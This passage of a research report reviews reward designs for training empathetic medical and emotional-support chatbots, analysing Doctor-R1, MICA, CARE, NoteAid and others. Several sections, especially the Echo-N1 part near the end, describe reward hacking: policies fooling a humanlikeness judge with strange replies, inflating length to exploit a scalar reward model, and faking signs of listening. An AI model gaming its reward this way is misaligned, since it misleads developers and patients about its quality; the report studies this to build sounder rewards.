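The safety penalty lowers the reward for some failures to listen. In one case, a patient who had had bronchitis for a month mentioned over-the-counter medicines without naming them. Doctor-R1 asked about humidifiers, steam and chest tightness, but not about the medicines. The judge gave it 4 for accuracy but −2 for safety, because advice could be dangerous if Doctor-R1 didn't know what the patient was taking. The penalty made the reward −1.0, whereas the weighted average alone would have given 0.33.

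Other failures of listening lower the reward very little. A 37-year-old woman with high blood pressure might have a narrowed kidney artery. The hospital wanted a scan, but she refused for privacy reasons and asked for alternatives. The reasoning Doctor-R1 generated before its reply included her concern. The reply itself contained questions about kidney function tests, urine output, swelling and drowsiness, but didn't mention privacy or alternatives. The judge identified the omission and gave 3 for completeness and 2 for empathy. The other scores were good, so the reply still received 22.3 of 31 points, or 0.719.

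If Doctor-R1 had addressed her concern and received 5 on both of those qualities, its reward would have been 0.813. Ignoring her request therefore lowered the reward by less than 0.1, about the same as scoring one point lower on each of safety, reasoning and accuracy.

Neither penalty specifically covers a failure to understand the patient. The judge's instructions list ignoring key information as a flaw in reasoning, so a gross misreading could trigger the −0.75 penalty. But the judge looks for this flaw in the chatbot's written reasoning, which in the woman's case mentioned privacy and scored 4. The "empathy and clarity" score doesn't cover this failure either, since it mostly measures how a reply sounds.

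The penalties can also obscure smaller differences between replies. Suppose four replies to the woman earn 0.719, 0.719, 0.719 and 0.813. Under GRPO, the reply that addresses her concern gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. If one of those three had instead been unsafe and received −1.0, the reply that addresses her concern would get 0.66 and the two that ignore it would get 0.54. The update would then encourage ignoring her concern nearly as strongly as addressing it. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for safety early in training, when unsafe replies are common, but it is a reason to monitor what the policy learns from such groups.

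### What Doctor-R1's reward changed

To find out what each part of the reward contributed, Lai and colleagues retrained the chatbot without it:

| Variant | Emergency referrals | Unsafe replies | Communication | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 54.44 | 0.8% | 47.16 | 4.39 |
| No penalties | 52.72 | 1.8% | 46.86 | 4.19 |
| No weight on empathy or humility | 54.31 | 1.0% | 39.40 | 3.88 |
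| No reward for individual turns | 52.21 | 1.8% | 39.05 | 3.82 |

The referral and communication figures are HealthBench scores judged by GPT-4.1. Removing the weights for empathy and humility lowered the communication score nearly as much as removing the whole per-turn reward, so these two small weights seem to have had a large effect.

The safety result is weaker than it looks. If the percentages refer to the 500 main test cases, the penalties reduced unsafe replies from nine to four. The evaluator that supplied the training reward also counted the unsafe replies and scored empathy, so the results in those two columns partly reflect training to score well with that evaluator.

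Some of the communication figures also need checking. The figure of 39.40 appears again for two variants, one trained with PPO, an older algorithm, and one that used a simpler method of retrieving past consultations. These two variants have identical results on all thirteen HealthBench numbers, which suggests a copying error.

MAQuE, a separate test with simulated patients, better shows what the chatbot learned. Doctor-R1's empathy score rose from 43.2 before training to 93.8 afterwards, but the share of relevant information that its questions covered rose only from 33.5% to 38.5%. Most of the gain in empathy came from the per-turn reward, which added 30.6 points to empathy and 2.4 to coverage. After a single turn, the LLM judge already gave Doctor-R1 a 76 for empathy, although the chatbot's questions had covered only 12% of the relevant information.

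Doctor-R1 also ranked first on all four qualities, including empathy, when five paid annotators without medical training compared its conversations with those of four other models. But the annotators were told to judge empathy by whether the tone conveyed care, respect and support. Their preference is therefore good evidence that the model sounds warm, but weaker evidence that patients would feel understood.

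Two physicians rated clinical competence in 80 dialogues and scored Doctor-R1 about the same as Baichuan-M2, a medical model four times its size. Lai and colleagues also compared their judge with the physicians on 40 cases and report a rank correlation above 0.24, and above 0.52 with GPT-4.1. They call the agreement moderately high, but 0.24 is weak for a judge that has to rank replies. The detailed comparison covers safety, accuracy, information gathering and completeness, so it doesn't test the judge's empathy scores.

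### Two rewards for emotional support

Kardia-R1 and Empathy-R1 are chatbots for emotional support, so neither reward includes a check on medical advice. Both write out their understanding of the person before they reply, much as RECAP has a chatbot do through prompts.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, have the chatbot write a summary of what the user means, some reasoning, a label for the user's emotion, and then the reply. The reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

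- *Format*: whether all four parts are present and correctly marked.
- *Emotion*: 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *Rubric*: an LLM judge's score for the reply's relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety.

Equal weights don't give the parts of the reward equal influence. Under GRPO, a part's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its score varies within a group of replies. The chatbot practises the format in an earlier stage of training, so most of its replies will probably get the same format score, and GRPO then cancels that third of the reward. The emotion label has more influence because its score can only be 0 or 1. For example, if two replies are correctly formatted, one with the right label and a rubric score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.83, while one with the wrong label and a rubric score of 0.9 gets 0.63. The better reply to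 the user therefore gets the lower reward.

The written summary of the user is also almost unsupervised. The format score checks that the summary exists, and the judge grades only the final reply. A chatbot could misunderstand why someone is angry but still label the emotion "angry" correctly and write a pleasant reply. Only the judge's "relevance" score could then reflect the mistake.

Most of Kardia-R1's improvement came before reinforcement learning. For one 7-billion-parameter version, training on example conversations raised its empathy score from 2.59 to 3.74 out of 5, and reinforcement learning with the rubric reward then raised it to 3.79. The same two steps raised its accuracy on emotion labels from 9.54% to 66.41% and then to 66.53%. The rubric reward helped more with keeping to the persona, raising that score from 4.39 to 4.64. It also worked better than a reward model fitted to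 preferences, with which the same version scored 3.10 for empathy. Three psychology experts who compared 160 cases preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o, particularly for empathy and relevance.

*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a chatbot to reply to long Chinese posts about mental health. Before replying, the chatbot writes about the person's emotions and circumstances, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the reply, and how to respond. The reward gives 1 point for following this format and 1 point if the reply is close enough to the post.

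To measure closeness, a reward model turns the post and the reply into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares their directions with cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues trained it on triplets containing a post $q$, a counsellor's answer $a^+$ and a poor answer $a^-$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(q, a^-) - \cos(q, a^+) + m\big)$$

The loss is zero when the counsellor's answer is closer to the post than the poor answer is, by at least the margin $m$. The poor answers included replies with the wrong emotion, generic sentences common in the data, and replies to other people's posts. These were well chosen, because a reply that would suit anybody should score badly. A developer could train a medical reward model similarly, using good replies to other patients as the poor answers.

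A reply can be close to a patient's message and still be wrong. The man who fears insulin because of his aunt's amputation could be told that insulin probably caused the amputation, and that reply might be as close to his message as one that corrects the belief. The reward also doesn't increase as a reply gets further above the threshold, so if all four sampled replies pass, the policy learns nothing about which one is best.

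Twenty members of the public ranked the replies of six models on a 100-post sample. They put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time on the team's own dataset, against 16.3% for the next model, and 37.5% of the time on an older dataset, against 28.0%. They were told to consider whether each reply identified the person's core problem and gave practical suggestions, as well as whether it was comforting. The tests that removed parts of the training used only automatic text measures, so the human rankings don't show which part of the method made people prefer its replies.

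### Three ways to combine the same scores

The choice of rule can reverse the order of two replies even when everyone agrees on the separate scores. Take the two replies to the woman who fell in her kitchen: the gentle one that suggests a pill box (A) and the brisk one that tells her to ring the prescriber (B). Suppose a careful judge gives them these invented scores:

| Reply | Listening | Understanding | Action | Warmth |
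|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ordinary mean is 0.55 for A and 0.525 for B, so it favours the pill box. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4)^{1/4}$$

This gives 0.47 for A and 0.50 for B. A rule that rejects any reply scoring below 0.3 for action also favours B, because A scores only 0.2.

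The mean counts a point of warmth the same as a point of action. Developers can weight the qualities differently, but the result can be very sensitive to the weights. If warmth has weight $w$ and the other three qualities share the rest equally, A scores $0.4 + 0.6w$ and B scores $0.6 - 0.3w$, so they tie when $w$ is about 0.22. Lowering the weight on warmth from 25% to 20% would therefore put B ahead of A, and few developers could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

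The geometric mean heavily penalizes neglect of any quality. Raising A's action from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05 to its score, while raising its warmth from 0.9 to 1.0 would add only about 0.01. But a single zero makes the whole score zero, and a perfect answer to the question about fasting before a cholesterol test might have no warmth. The developer would have to leave warmth out for such questions or give it a floor above zero. Small errors by the judge also change the result more when a quality's score is low.

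A minimum score is the clearest way to mark some failures as unacceptable. It works well for definite judgements, such as whether a reply tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. It works less well where judges are unreliable, because a reply scoring 0.29 fails and one scoring 0.31 passes. If every reply in a group fails and receives the same penalty, GRPO also has no signal about which was least bad. A minimum also has no effect on replies that meet it, so if A's action score rose to 0.3, its mean would be 0.575 and it would beat B again.

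For a medical chatbot, it seems safest to set minimum scores for safety and for advice that fits the patient, then take a geometric mean of the qualities that the message calls for. Replies below a minimum could keep part of their ordinary score after the penalty, so that a near miss still earns a higher reward than a much worse reply.

### Who should set the weights

Developers usually choose how much weight each quality gets in the reward. Lai and colleagues say they chose the weights empirically to reflect the behaviour they wanted, and they adjusted the weights and penalties after early versions repeated empathetic statements to gain reward. This is reasonable engineering, but it gives patients no say in how much being heard should count.

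Patients could supply weights without having to name any numbers. They would choose between pairs of replies that a judge had already scored, and the developer would fit the weights to their choices with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,(s_{i,A} - s_{i,B})\Big)$$

Here $s_{i,A}$ is reply A's score for quality $i$. If patients kept choosing replies that scored higher for understanding, the weight on understanding would rise. The developer could also inspect the weights, which is harder with a reward model that gives only an overall score.

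However, this method would reproduce patients' blind spots, including their failure to notice potential harm in Armbruster's study. Clinicians should therefore set the minimums for safety and fit, and patients should choose only between replies that meet them. The weights will probably also have to vary with the situation, since people may want something quite different when hearing bad news than when learning their test results.

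### Written principles for AI feedback

Instead of assigning points, a developer can give an LLM judge a written description of good communication. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, tested how much the description matters. A "constitution" here is a set of written guidelines that a critic model uses to give feedback.

They used copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play a doctor, a patient and a critic. After a first conversation, the critic gave the doctor up to 100 words of feedback, and the doctor then spoke to the patient again. The critic had one of four sets of instructions:

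- *Best Practices*: a long list of guidelines for patient-centred communication.
- *Empathetic*: the three EPITOME scales.
- *Doctor*: feedback for a doctor, with no guidelines.
- *No constitution*: a request for feedback, with no guidelines or role.

In the study, 215 people compared the final conversations on six aspects of communication. Best Practices did best at building the relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. The Empathetic version helped only with responding to emotions. No constitution beat the baseline, which used none, at gathering or providing information. Best Practices did worse than the baseline at making sure the patient knew what to do next. Many raters disliked wordy or very emotional replies, even when they rated them as more empathetic.

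Redgate and colleagues suggest that exchanging information requires planning and a grasp of what the other person knows, while a model can imitate emotional sensitivity by adding suitable phrases. Their results fit this explanation, but they come from only eight conversations, two for each set of instructions. The researchers also added the critic's feedback to the doctor's prompt rather than using it to train the model. The question about "gathering information" was whether the patient had the chance to ask everything they wanted to, so a doctor could do well on it without drawing out any new facts.

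Doctor-R1 later compared rewards by actually training a model, and its results point in a similar direction. Adding the per-turn reward raised the model's HealthBench communication score from 39.05 to 47.16 but its context-seeking score only from 25.22 to 26.39, although the reward gave information gathering more weight than empathy. Over the whole of training, the context-seeking score rose from 16.42 to 26.39, but training on example dialogues alone had already brought it to 22.83.

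The timing of the score may be part of the problem, because the judge grades each question before the patient answers it. Some newer rewards therefore depend on what changes from one turn to the next.

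## Rewarding listening over a whole conversation

A judge that scores each question before the patient answers, as Doctor-R1's does, can only estimate how useful the question will be. Suppose the chatbot asks the woman who skips her blood pressure tablets what makes them hard to take, and she mentions her fall. The chatbot could then send her back to the prescriber or recommend a pill box. A score for the question can't distinguish these two conversations, because they are identical until after she answers.

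The developer could score the whole conversation at the end, but then it isn't clear which replies deserve the credit (the credit-assignment problem). Suppose a conversation has ten replies and ends in good advice. Basic GRPO would give all ten the same advantage, so the question that uncovered the fall would get no more credit than a stock sentence of sympathy two turns later.

Scoring each turn separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. GRPO compares several replies to the same message, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MICA* that conversations stop matching after the first turn. A woman may have mentioned her fall in one conversation but not in another. A developer could sample four replies at every turn of every conversation, but ten turns would produce more than a million conversations. The developer could instead train a second model, called a critic, to predict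 how well a conversation will go from any point, and credit each reply for beating the prediction. Zhang and colleagues consider a reliable critic difficult to train for long conversations because its errors can build up.

### Rewarding a change in the user's needs

MICA is a training method for emotional-support chatbots, not medical ones. A language model plays a user with a problem, and an LLM judge tracks three needs over the conversation. The cognitive need is to have one's situation and thinking understood, the affective need is to have one's feelings acknowledged and soothed, and the proactive need is to feel able to act. The cognitive need is close to this report's definition of understanding. The proactive need is only loosely related to responsive action, since a reply can make someone feel able to act on bad advice.

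The three needs form a vector $(x, y, z)$, and zero means that the user needs nothing more of that kind. After each reply, the judge updates the vector. The remaining distance to zero is

$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

and the reward for the reply is the fall in that distance:

$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

Suppose a user starts at (3, 4, 0), which is a distance of 5. A reply that soothes some of the distress moves the user to (3, 2, 0), a distance of $\sqrt{13}$ or about 3.61, and earns a reward of about 1.39. If the reply had instead reduced the cognitive need by the same two points, the user would be at (1, 4, 0) and the reward would be about 0.88. The formula therefore gives larger rewards to replies that address the user's greatest need, which a chatbot has to work out from what the user says.

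As written, the formula also penalises giving more comfort than the user needs. If a user at (3, 0, 0) gets another soothing reply and the judge moves the second number to −1, the distance grows from 3 to 3.16 and the reply loses 0.16.

Adding up the rewards over a conversation of $T$ turns gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (\phi_0 - \phi_1) + (\phi_1 - \phi_2) + \dots + (\phi_{T-1} - \phi_T) = \phi_0 - \phi_T$$

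The intermediate distances cancel, so the total reward depends only on where the user started and ended. The chatbot earns nothing for repeating comfort that has no effect on the user. It also can't gain by upsetting the user and then repairing the damage.

These results are exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. MICA multiplies rewards by 0.95 for each turn of delay, so comfort that wears off a turn later would still leave a small gain.

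A good question may receive no reward when the chatbot asks it. MICA therefore also gives each reply a "return", which is its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later replies. If a question receives a reward of 0 and the next reply, which uses the answer, receives 1.39, then with a discount factor of 0.95 the question's return is 0.95 × 1.39, or about 1.32. But the return also includes later rewards unrelated to the question.

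For each scenario, the policy holds four conversations. Half of a reply's advantage comes from comparing its return with the returns at the same turn of the other conversations. The other half comes from comparing its immediate reward with the rewards of all replies in all four conversations. The first comparison is imperfect because the third reply in one conversation answers a different message from the third reply in another. Zhang and colleagues accept this approximation to avoid sampling a million conversations or training a critic.

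### What MICA's credit assignment changed

Zhang and colleagues trained on 727 scenarios and tested on EMPA, a set of 30 private cases in which the chatbot has up to 45 turns to meet a simulated user's needs. In training, Qwen3-235B played the user and judged the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both in the test. GRPO received the same per-turn rewards as MICA but added them into one total for the conversation, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what credit assignment contributes:

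| Training | EMPA score, 7-billion model | EMPA score, 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, one total per conversation | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| Per-turn rewards only (REINFORCE++) | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 84.2 |

For the smaller model, most of the gain over GRPO came from giving each reply its own reward, and the returns added less. An 8-billion-parameter model showed smaller gains, scoring 33.7 with GRPO, 36.9 with per-turn rewards and 41.5 with MICA. When the researchers compared replies across all turns, rewarding the remaining distance instead of the change hardly helped that model. It scored 18.2, against 38.5 for rewarding the change, because the remaining distance mostly reflects what happened earlier in the conversation.

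Giving more weight to the returns also lengthened the test conversations from an average of about 27 turns to 32. Zhang and colleagues consider this suitable for emotional support, where help often takes time, but a patient asking about a missed dose would probably find 32 turns exhausting.

MICA doesn't measure the user's state independently. The vector is a running total of the judge's scores for the chatbot's replies, so empty comfort earns nothing only if the judge recognises that it is empty. Zhang and colleagues print one conversation in which a user celebrates learning to parallel park. The judge gave 11 of the 12 replies the same score, one point for each need, although those 11 range from a short cheer to a paragraph about making peace with one's past self. If the judge scores most replies alike, the reward can do little to distinguish listening from general encouragement.

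The choice of judge model in training made little difference. Across three judges, the number of EMPA cases each chatbot passed varied by at most one. The judges also mostly agreed on which needs a reply had met. MICA therefore probably doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but all the judges could overrate encouragement.

RLVER, an earlier emotional-support method by Wang, Ma and colleagues, bases its reward on the simulated user's emotions. Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as reducing a whole conversation to one number and training on it with a method such as GRPO. An emotion score reflects the effect on the user more directly than a judge's opinion of a reply does, but with only one number, a useful question and stock sympathy in the same conversation get the same credit. The score can also reward false reassurance, because it can make a patient feel better.

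### Criteria that change with the conversation

MICA changes how much each of its three needs counts as the user's state changes, but the needs stay the same. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution (CARE), which writes new criteria for every turn. CARE is unrelated to the CARE Measure that patients fill in, and it too is for emotional support rather than medicine.

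The method trains one model to write rubrics and then uses those rubrics to train the chatbot:

1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads existing support conversations and writes a rubric for the supporter's next reply. The rubric divides a total weight of 1 among cognitive, affective and proactive empathy and lists specific criteria for each. Two other models check the rubrics, leaving about 1,500 examples.
2. Qwen3-8B learns from these examples to write a rubric after seeing only the conversation so far.
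3. People compare pairs of replies to the same conversation, with three judgements per pair, which gives 2,800 preferences. Reinforcement learning then favours rubrics that score the preferred reply higher. It also favours rubrics whose weights match the kinds of support in that reply.
4. The rubric writer stays fixed while the chatbot trains. At each turn it writes one rubric, the chatbot samples six replies, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores all six against it.

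In one example, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The rubric weights proactive empathy at 0.45, cognitive empathy at 0.30 and affective empathy at 0.25. The sample reply averages 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 on these, respectively, so its weighted score is 3.25. Equal weights would have given 3.17.

Huang and colleagues used these scores in place of the original rewards in both RLVER's and MICA's training procedures. The results on EMPA for the version based on RLVER, all with the same 7-billion-parameter model, depend heavily on the judge:

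| Judge in the test | Untrained | RLVER | MICA, reproduced | CARE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.38 | 26.05 | 52.10 | 95.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.95 | 14.65 | 28.11 | 83.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.97 | 19.19 | 25.42 | 38.44 |

The CARE method scores highest with every judge. Its highest score comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a close relative of the model that scored its replies in training, and the gain is much smaller with GPT-5.5. The comparison with MICA may also be too favourable to CARE. With Gemini as the judge, Zhang and colleagues reported 15.7 for the untrained model, close to the 15.95 here, so the two scales seem comparable. But they reported 58.2 for MICA, about twice the reproduction's score. CARE's score of 83.54 would still be well ahead of that figure.

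Huang and colleagues also tested what each part of the rubric contributed, using SentientBench, another set of conversations with simulated users:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.41 |
| Equal weights | 64.20 |
| Fixed criteria | 41.62 |
| Rubric writer without step 3 | 28.21 |
| The reward model from MICA | 22.92 |

The specific criteria therefore mattered more than the weights, and the human preferences in step 3 mattered a great deal. Yet the finished rubric writer predicted preferences only moderately well. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics scored the preferred reply higher in 59.4% of cases, lower in 29.1% and the same in the rest.

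Huang and colleagues also found that their MICA chatbot mostly paraphrased what users said, and that their criteria made it ask more questions and offer more information and new ways of seeing a problem. On EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence, the CARE chatbots scored higher than the MICA chatbot for insight but lower for warmth with all three judges.

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also compared replies to 50 conversations without knowing which model had written each reply. Leaving out ties, they chose the CARE chatbot 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. They saw no real difference between RLVER and MICA, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored RLVER 46.53 and MICA 78.98 on SentientBench. The annotators judged only one reply per conversation, so they may have missed an advantage that MICA builds up over many turns. The simulated users may also exaggerate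 the difference.

The method has two gaps when used to reward listening. First, the judge still scores a question before the user answers it, so credit depends on whether the rubric writer expected the question to help. Second, because these scores replace MICA's reward, the rewards no longer cancel out over a conversation. A chatbot can earn full marks for acknowledging the same fear at every turn if each new rubric rewards acknowledgement.

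The learned weights would also need retraining for medicine. On average, affective empathy has the greatest weight until cognitive empathy overtakes it at about the eighth turn, and the weight on proactive empathy stays relatively small. This may suit someone talking through a break-up, but a reply to the man with crushing chest pain has to start by telling him to call an ambulance.

### Rewarding what the patient understood

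A developer can reward a chatbot for what its replies achieve instead of scoring the replies themselves. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, did this with NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge notes. They first taught a 3-billion-parameter model to converse using 8,000 made-up discharge notes, each with a made-up conversation. The chatbot then explained further notes to GPT-4o-mini, which played the patient. After each conversation, the simulated patient answered 5 to 10 multiple-choice questions about the note, and the share of correct answers became the reward.

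Kindness and length increase this reward only if they help the patient answer. During training, the chatbot's replies became shorter and their reading level fell slightly, from a US school grade of 7.6 to 7.2. The example conversations had already lowered it from 10.8. Jang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary detail confused the simulated patient and lowered the chatbot's score.

They also report higher scores for conversation strategies such as gathering information and responding to emotions. However, they divided the judge's ratings by the logarithm of the conversation's length, so a shorter conversation scores higher for the same rating. They acknowledge that some of these strategies deteriorated during reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because the reward didn't include them.

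Thirteen students then played patients, chatting for 15 minutes with an educator about a real discharge note that the students couldn't see. Those taught by the chatbot got 71.9% of the questions right, compared with 65.0% for those taught by other students and 75.0% for those taught by an expert. With only four or five students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

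The reward measures whether the patient understood the chatbot, not whether the chatbot understood the patient. Listening raises the reward only if finding out what confuses the patient leads to more correct answers. A chatbot could score well by reciting the main points of the note to everyone. If the coarctation patient had a discharge note, the test might cover medicines and follow-up appointments but not the life-expectancy figure of 35, so addressing that fear would take time without raising the reward. A developer could add questions about what the patient had wanted to know, such as what to tell the sons in the chemotherapy patient's case.

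### Rewarding useful questions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) examines the fact-finding side of listening. It compares rewards for the final decision alone with "dense" rewards, which also give credit for steps along the way. The three synthetic medical tasks were deciding on a prescription refill, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting a blood thinner. The model, MedGemma-4B, could ask a simulator about one finding at a time or stop and choose an action.

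The basic reward is the value of the chosen action minus a small cost for each question:

$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

$U$ comes from a table the researchers wrote, which gives each action a value for each condition the patient might actually have, and $n$ is the number of questions asked. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. The penalty for questions is meant to stop the model from asking everything, but it also lets the model easily raise its score by asking less and guessing.

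The dense version adds credit for reducing uncertainty. The researchers know how common each finding is in each condition, so after every answer they can calculate the probability of each condition. They measure the uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when all the conditions are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

$$H = -\sum_{\mu} p(\mu)\log p(\mu)$$

The credit for a question is the fall in entropy after its answer. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be at high or low risk, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the answer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the question receives a credit of 0.53 before weighting. A repeated or irrelevant question leaves the probabilities unchanged and receives no credit.

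Like MICA's rewards, these credits cancel out when added up, leaving the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. Murphy and Saenz add this total to the reward for the complete conversation. The model therefore learns to finish better informed, but the update still doesn't identify which question helped. The formula can also penalize a question that gets a surprising answer. If a patient seems 90% likely to be at low risk and then reports something that makes the odds even, the uncertainty rises and the question loses 0.53, even though it may have been the most important one in the conversation. The model can recover the loss only if it keeps asking questions until the patient's risk is clear again.

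The result most relevant to medical chatbots is that training on the outcome alone often raised the average reward while teaching the model to stop after one question or to choose a middling action that suited common cases. In one case of high-risk abdominal pain, the best possible strategy gathered four findings before starting emergency treatment. The outcome-trained model committed to an action after one finding, while the model trained with dense credit chose the right action after four. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often either model behaved this way.

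In the diagnostic task, dense credit gave better results than the outcome reward across three training runs. It also avoided the collapse on high-risk cases that occurred in some of the outcome-only runs. But only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so there is little evidence about emergencies. The right amount of credit differed between tasks, and too much led to unnecessary questions. When Murphy and Saenz started from a model that already asked careful questions, reinforcement learning raised its average reward by cutting some of them, but the model did worse on high-risk cases.

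That last result is a concern for anyone who plans to teach a chatbot to listen well from example conversations and then improve it with an outcome reward, because a question that matters in one consultation out of thirty seems unnecessary in the rest.

### How realistic are the simulated patients?

All these rewards depend on a simulated patient or user. If the simulation reacts differently from real people, better credit assignment will only teach the chatbot to suit the simulation more efficiently.

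The researchers did more to test their judges than their simulated patients. During training, Zhang and colleagues changed the judge but always used the same model to play the user. The chatbot's skill did carry over to a second simulation with Gemini as the user. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may not behave like real patients. Murphy and Saenz left out vague, mistaken and conflicting answers so that they could calculate the best strategy exactly. Human ratings may not reliably show whether a simulated patient is realistic, since raters of the French exam dialogues barely agreed about naturalness.

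Comparing how simulated and real patients behave would be more informative. A developer could code real and simulated consultations with VR-CoDES and check whether patients volunteer the same share of their worries in both. The developer could also have the same simulated patient talk to an attentive chatbot and to one that only repeats stock sympathy. If the simulated patient reveals as much to both and its mood improves equally, a reward based on its reactions can't train a chatbot to listen.

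If a simulated patient is too easily comforted, sympathy becomes the quickest way to earn a reward. Suppose the woman who fell becomes calm as soon as the chatbot says how frightening that must have been. Under MICA's formula, that sentence could earn 1.39, the same as a reply that identified why she was afraid. The chatbot could not earn the reward again once her need reached zero, but it would have no reason to find out whether she had hit her head. Under RLVER's reward, it could reach a good final emotion score without mentioning the tablets.

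A chatbot doesn't need to ask questions when a simulated patient is too forthcoming. In the parallel-parking conversation, the user describes a harsh driving instructor, a childhood of falling off bicycles, a choir teacher who told her to mime and three failed parking tests. The chatbot asks no real questions in twelve turns, and the user keeps confiding anyway. A chatbot trained on users like this learns to encourage and wait. Montemayor and colleagues note that real patients often only hint at a worry until the listener picks up on it.

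The simulator in Murphy and Saenz's study withholds information until the model asks for it, which is better for teaching the model to ask questions. But it always answers truthfully, whatever the model said before. Real patients may be too embarrassed to admit they missed tablets, particularly if the chatbot sounds disapproving. A model trained only on this simulator could learn which facts to ask for but not how to make people willing to share them.

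Simulated patients can also be too easy to teach. GPT-4o-mini has extensive medical knowledge, so it may follow an explanation that would confuse a frightened patient, or answer some of the test questions from general knowledge. Each question has three options, so a random guess is right a third of the time. NoteAid-Chatbot also had trouble when the students asked several questions in one message, while the human educators answered each question in order. Jang and colleagues think the chatbot had trouble because its training conversations followed a strict pattern of turns.

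More varied simulated patients would help with most of these problems. In one version, the woman with the tablets would mention the fall only if the chatbot asked what made the tablets hard to take. In another, she would deny any difficulty until the chatbot said that many people skip doses. The outcome reward would then depend on whether the final advice dealt with the dizziness, which a chatbot could do only by luck if it never asked. But some simulated patients should have nothing to reveal. If every patient hides something, the chatbot will learn to question someone who only wants to know how long to fast before a blood test.

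## How training for empathy goes wrong

More realistic simulated patients would increase the reward for listening, but a policy learns whatever raises its score, and training for empathy can go wrong in two ways. The chatbot may learn to imitate the signs of listening. For example, it might correctly repeat the whole story back to the woman who fell in her kitchen, then recommend a pill box. Or it may become warmer but less truthful, and kindly tell the man who fears insulin that he is right to fear it. A fact-check would catch the insulin reply but not the pill box reply, which contains no false statement.

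### A rising reward and strange replies

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI companion, a chatbot for emotional conversation rather than medicine. They rewarded it for empathy and for "humanlikeness", or sounding as if a person had written its replies. To score humanlikeness, they first prompted an existing language model to judge whether a person or a machine had written each reply. The reward kept rising while the chatbot wrote strange replies that fooled the judge.

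The researchers then showed such replies to three leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5% of them correctly, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%. Low scores were likely, since the researchers had picked replies that had fooled a judge. But the three models also classified only 42% to 51% of ordinary examples correctly, about as good as guessing if half the examples were human.

Empathy was easier to judge than listening. Gemini picked the more empathic of two replies about 90% of the time, but only with a very long prompt that psychologists had helped design. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shortened the prompt, and using the full version for every training reply would have been slow and expensive, so they trained their own judges for both listening and empathy.

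The researchers' first humanlikeness judge evaluated only the reply. It caught 90.6% of the strange replies, but the policy trained against it learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. Another version, which also took the conversation as input, caught only 31.3% of the strange replies but was the only one they could use for training. In some of that judge's training examples, the researchers had replaced the user's last message with one from a different conversation, so it had to detect replies that no longer fit. This ability also matters when training a chatbot to listen, because a reply can sound attentive but have nothing to do with the patient's problem.

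### Making the empathy reward harder to exploit

For empathy, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preference pairs. A scalar reward model outputs a number directly. A generative one writes out its reasoning first, here by inferring what this user is like and then asking whether the reply suits them. The scalar model was more accurate on new pairs, but it was much worse to train with:

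| Reward model | Accuracy on test examples | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness, reply only | 90.8% | Natural wording, poor logic |
| Humanlikeness, with conversation | 89.5% | Usable |
| Empathy, scalar | 98.0% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, generative | 93.3% | Steady rise in reward |

The scalar model had learned to score longer replies higher. The preferred reply in its training pairs was usually the longer one, and when the researchers checked by hand, longer replies often were better. Favoring longer replies therefore worked well on the test pairs, but it stopped working once the policy could generate replies of any length.

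They also tried two changes to how the scalar model's output became a reward. In one, the model estimated the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed reference answer, instead of scoring the reply by itself. With this change, reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. If the coarctation patient's question had a reference answer, a reply would have to improve on a decent explanation of the life-expectancy figure to receive any reward.

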